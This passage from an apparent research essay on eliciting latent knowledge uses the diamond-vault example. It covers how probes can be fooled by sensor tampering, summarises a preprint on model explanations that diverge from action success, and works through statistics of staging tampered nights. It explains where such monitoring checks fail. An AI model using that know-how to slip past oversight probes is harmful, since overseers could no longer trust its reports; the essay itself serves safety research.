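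The four standards together are much stricter than VINC-S or the 2026 combinations, none of which checks whether the model uses what the probe reads. But even these four standards don't settle the case of the vault. Consider the predictor whose single hidden quantity means "diamond, or picture held before both cameras". On untampered nights this quantity is accurate. Readings from it can be coherent, the same rule can work in every room of the building, and the predictor uses it to predict the images. It fails only the standards of accuracy and uniformity, and only on nights with a picture, so the owner needs labels from those nights to find this out.

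### Successful actions with wrong explanations

The standard of use assumes that better beliefs usually lead to better results. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that language models can get good results from poor beliefs and poor results from good ones, and that their explanations sound coherent in both cases. His preprint reports two experiments in which a model repeatedly chose a change to a system, explained why it should help, and then received new measurements.

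In the first experiment, the model tuned how a compiler translates a program, to make the program run faster. Its inputs showed only indirectly what the hardware was doing. In the second, it chose settings for training a neural network, and its inputs showed directly whether the training was going well.

| | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
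| Settings for training a network | 60% | 90% |

If both columns cover the same steps, the first row implies that at least 31% of the compiler steps succeeded with an explanation that didn't match. In one case, the explanation was that the changes would reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program became up to 1.27% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the second row, at least 30% of the steps had a matching explanation but an action that didn't help. For example, one explanation correctly identified what had made the training unstable, but the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after the model's remedy.

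These results support the modest claim that a correct explanation and a successful action can occur without each other. The claim about coherence has much less support, because Chacón Sartori didn't measure coherence. He treated it as constant because the output format required the model to set out its reasoning in steps, but a model can follow that format and still contradict itself.

The experiments also can't show that the visibility of the causes makes the difference, as he acknowledges. The tasks also differed in the number of options, with 12 in one and 24 in the other, and the model's training text probably contained more established advice about compilers. Nobody varied how much the model could see within a single task. The measure of correctness is also rough, since it counts an explanation as correct if the predicted measurement changes as expected, even by coincidence.

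The preprint still suggests that researchers can't conclude a model ignores a representation just because correcting it doesn't improve performance. The model may have used the corrected belief and then chosen a poor action, as it did with the unstable training. A safer test is to look for the specific change in output that the belief should cause.

### Finding the nights that matter

All these methods depend on having labels for cases in which truth and its imitations differ. Suppose that on 1% of nights the two cameras show a diamond only because someone is holding a picture in front of both. The cameras agree on those nights, so comparing them reveals nothing. If the owner opens the vault on 100 nights chosen at random, the probability that none of them is a night with a picture is

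0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More checks help quickly at this rate, but not if the pictures are much rarer.

| Random checks | Chance of missing every picture, if 1 night in 100 has one | If 1 night in 10,000 has one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

Finding one such night is also not enough to train a good probe. With one picture among 100 checked nights, a probe that reports a diamond whenever the cameras show one is right 99% of the time. A probe that tracks the diamond itself would gain only one percentage point of accuracy, so training would favor it only slightly, and a little label noise could remove that advantage.

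The owner can do much better by staging the cases. Suppose that on 50 nights the guards remove the diamond and hold a picture of it up to the camera, and on another 50 they leave everything as usual. A probe that follows the images is right only half the time, while one that follows the diamond can be right every time. The owner knows the correct label for each night because the guards set it up, even if the video would fool anyone.

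Roger and colleagues made a similar choice for their vault programs. They raised the share of fake positives to 10% of the untrusted training cases and 40% of the cases used for testing, although they expected tampering to be rarer in practice. They could do this because they had written the tampering themselves. A common remedy for rare cases is to repeat them in training, but someone must first identify at least one.

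Staging changes how often pictures occur, so the owner has to correct for that when using the probe. Suppose the probe catches 95% of pictures and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary nights. In a staged test where half the nights have pictures, 95% of its alarms are right. If only 1% of real nights have pictures, the probe will average 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 nights, so only about 16% of its alarms are right. That may still be acceptable if opening the vault takes little effort.

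Staged nights also differ from real thefts, and a probe might learn those differences instead of whether the diamond is there. If the guards always use the same picture, the probe may recognise that picture. The owner could vary the staging and hold back one method of deception for testing, for example by training on pictures and testing on a glass decoy. Success would be evidence that the probe follows the diamond and not the marks of a particular trick. The test would still cover only tricks the owner had thought of and could carry out, while a system that searches through thousands of plans might find a different kind.

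Staging also cannot add information that the predictor lacks. If the predictor receives nothing that distinguishes a glass copy from the diamond, no probe can tell them apart either, even with a correct label for every night.
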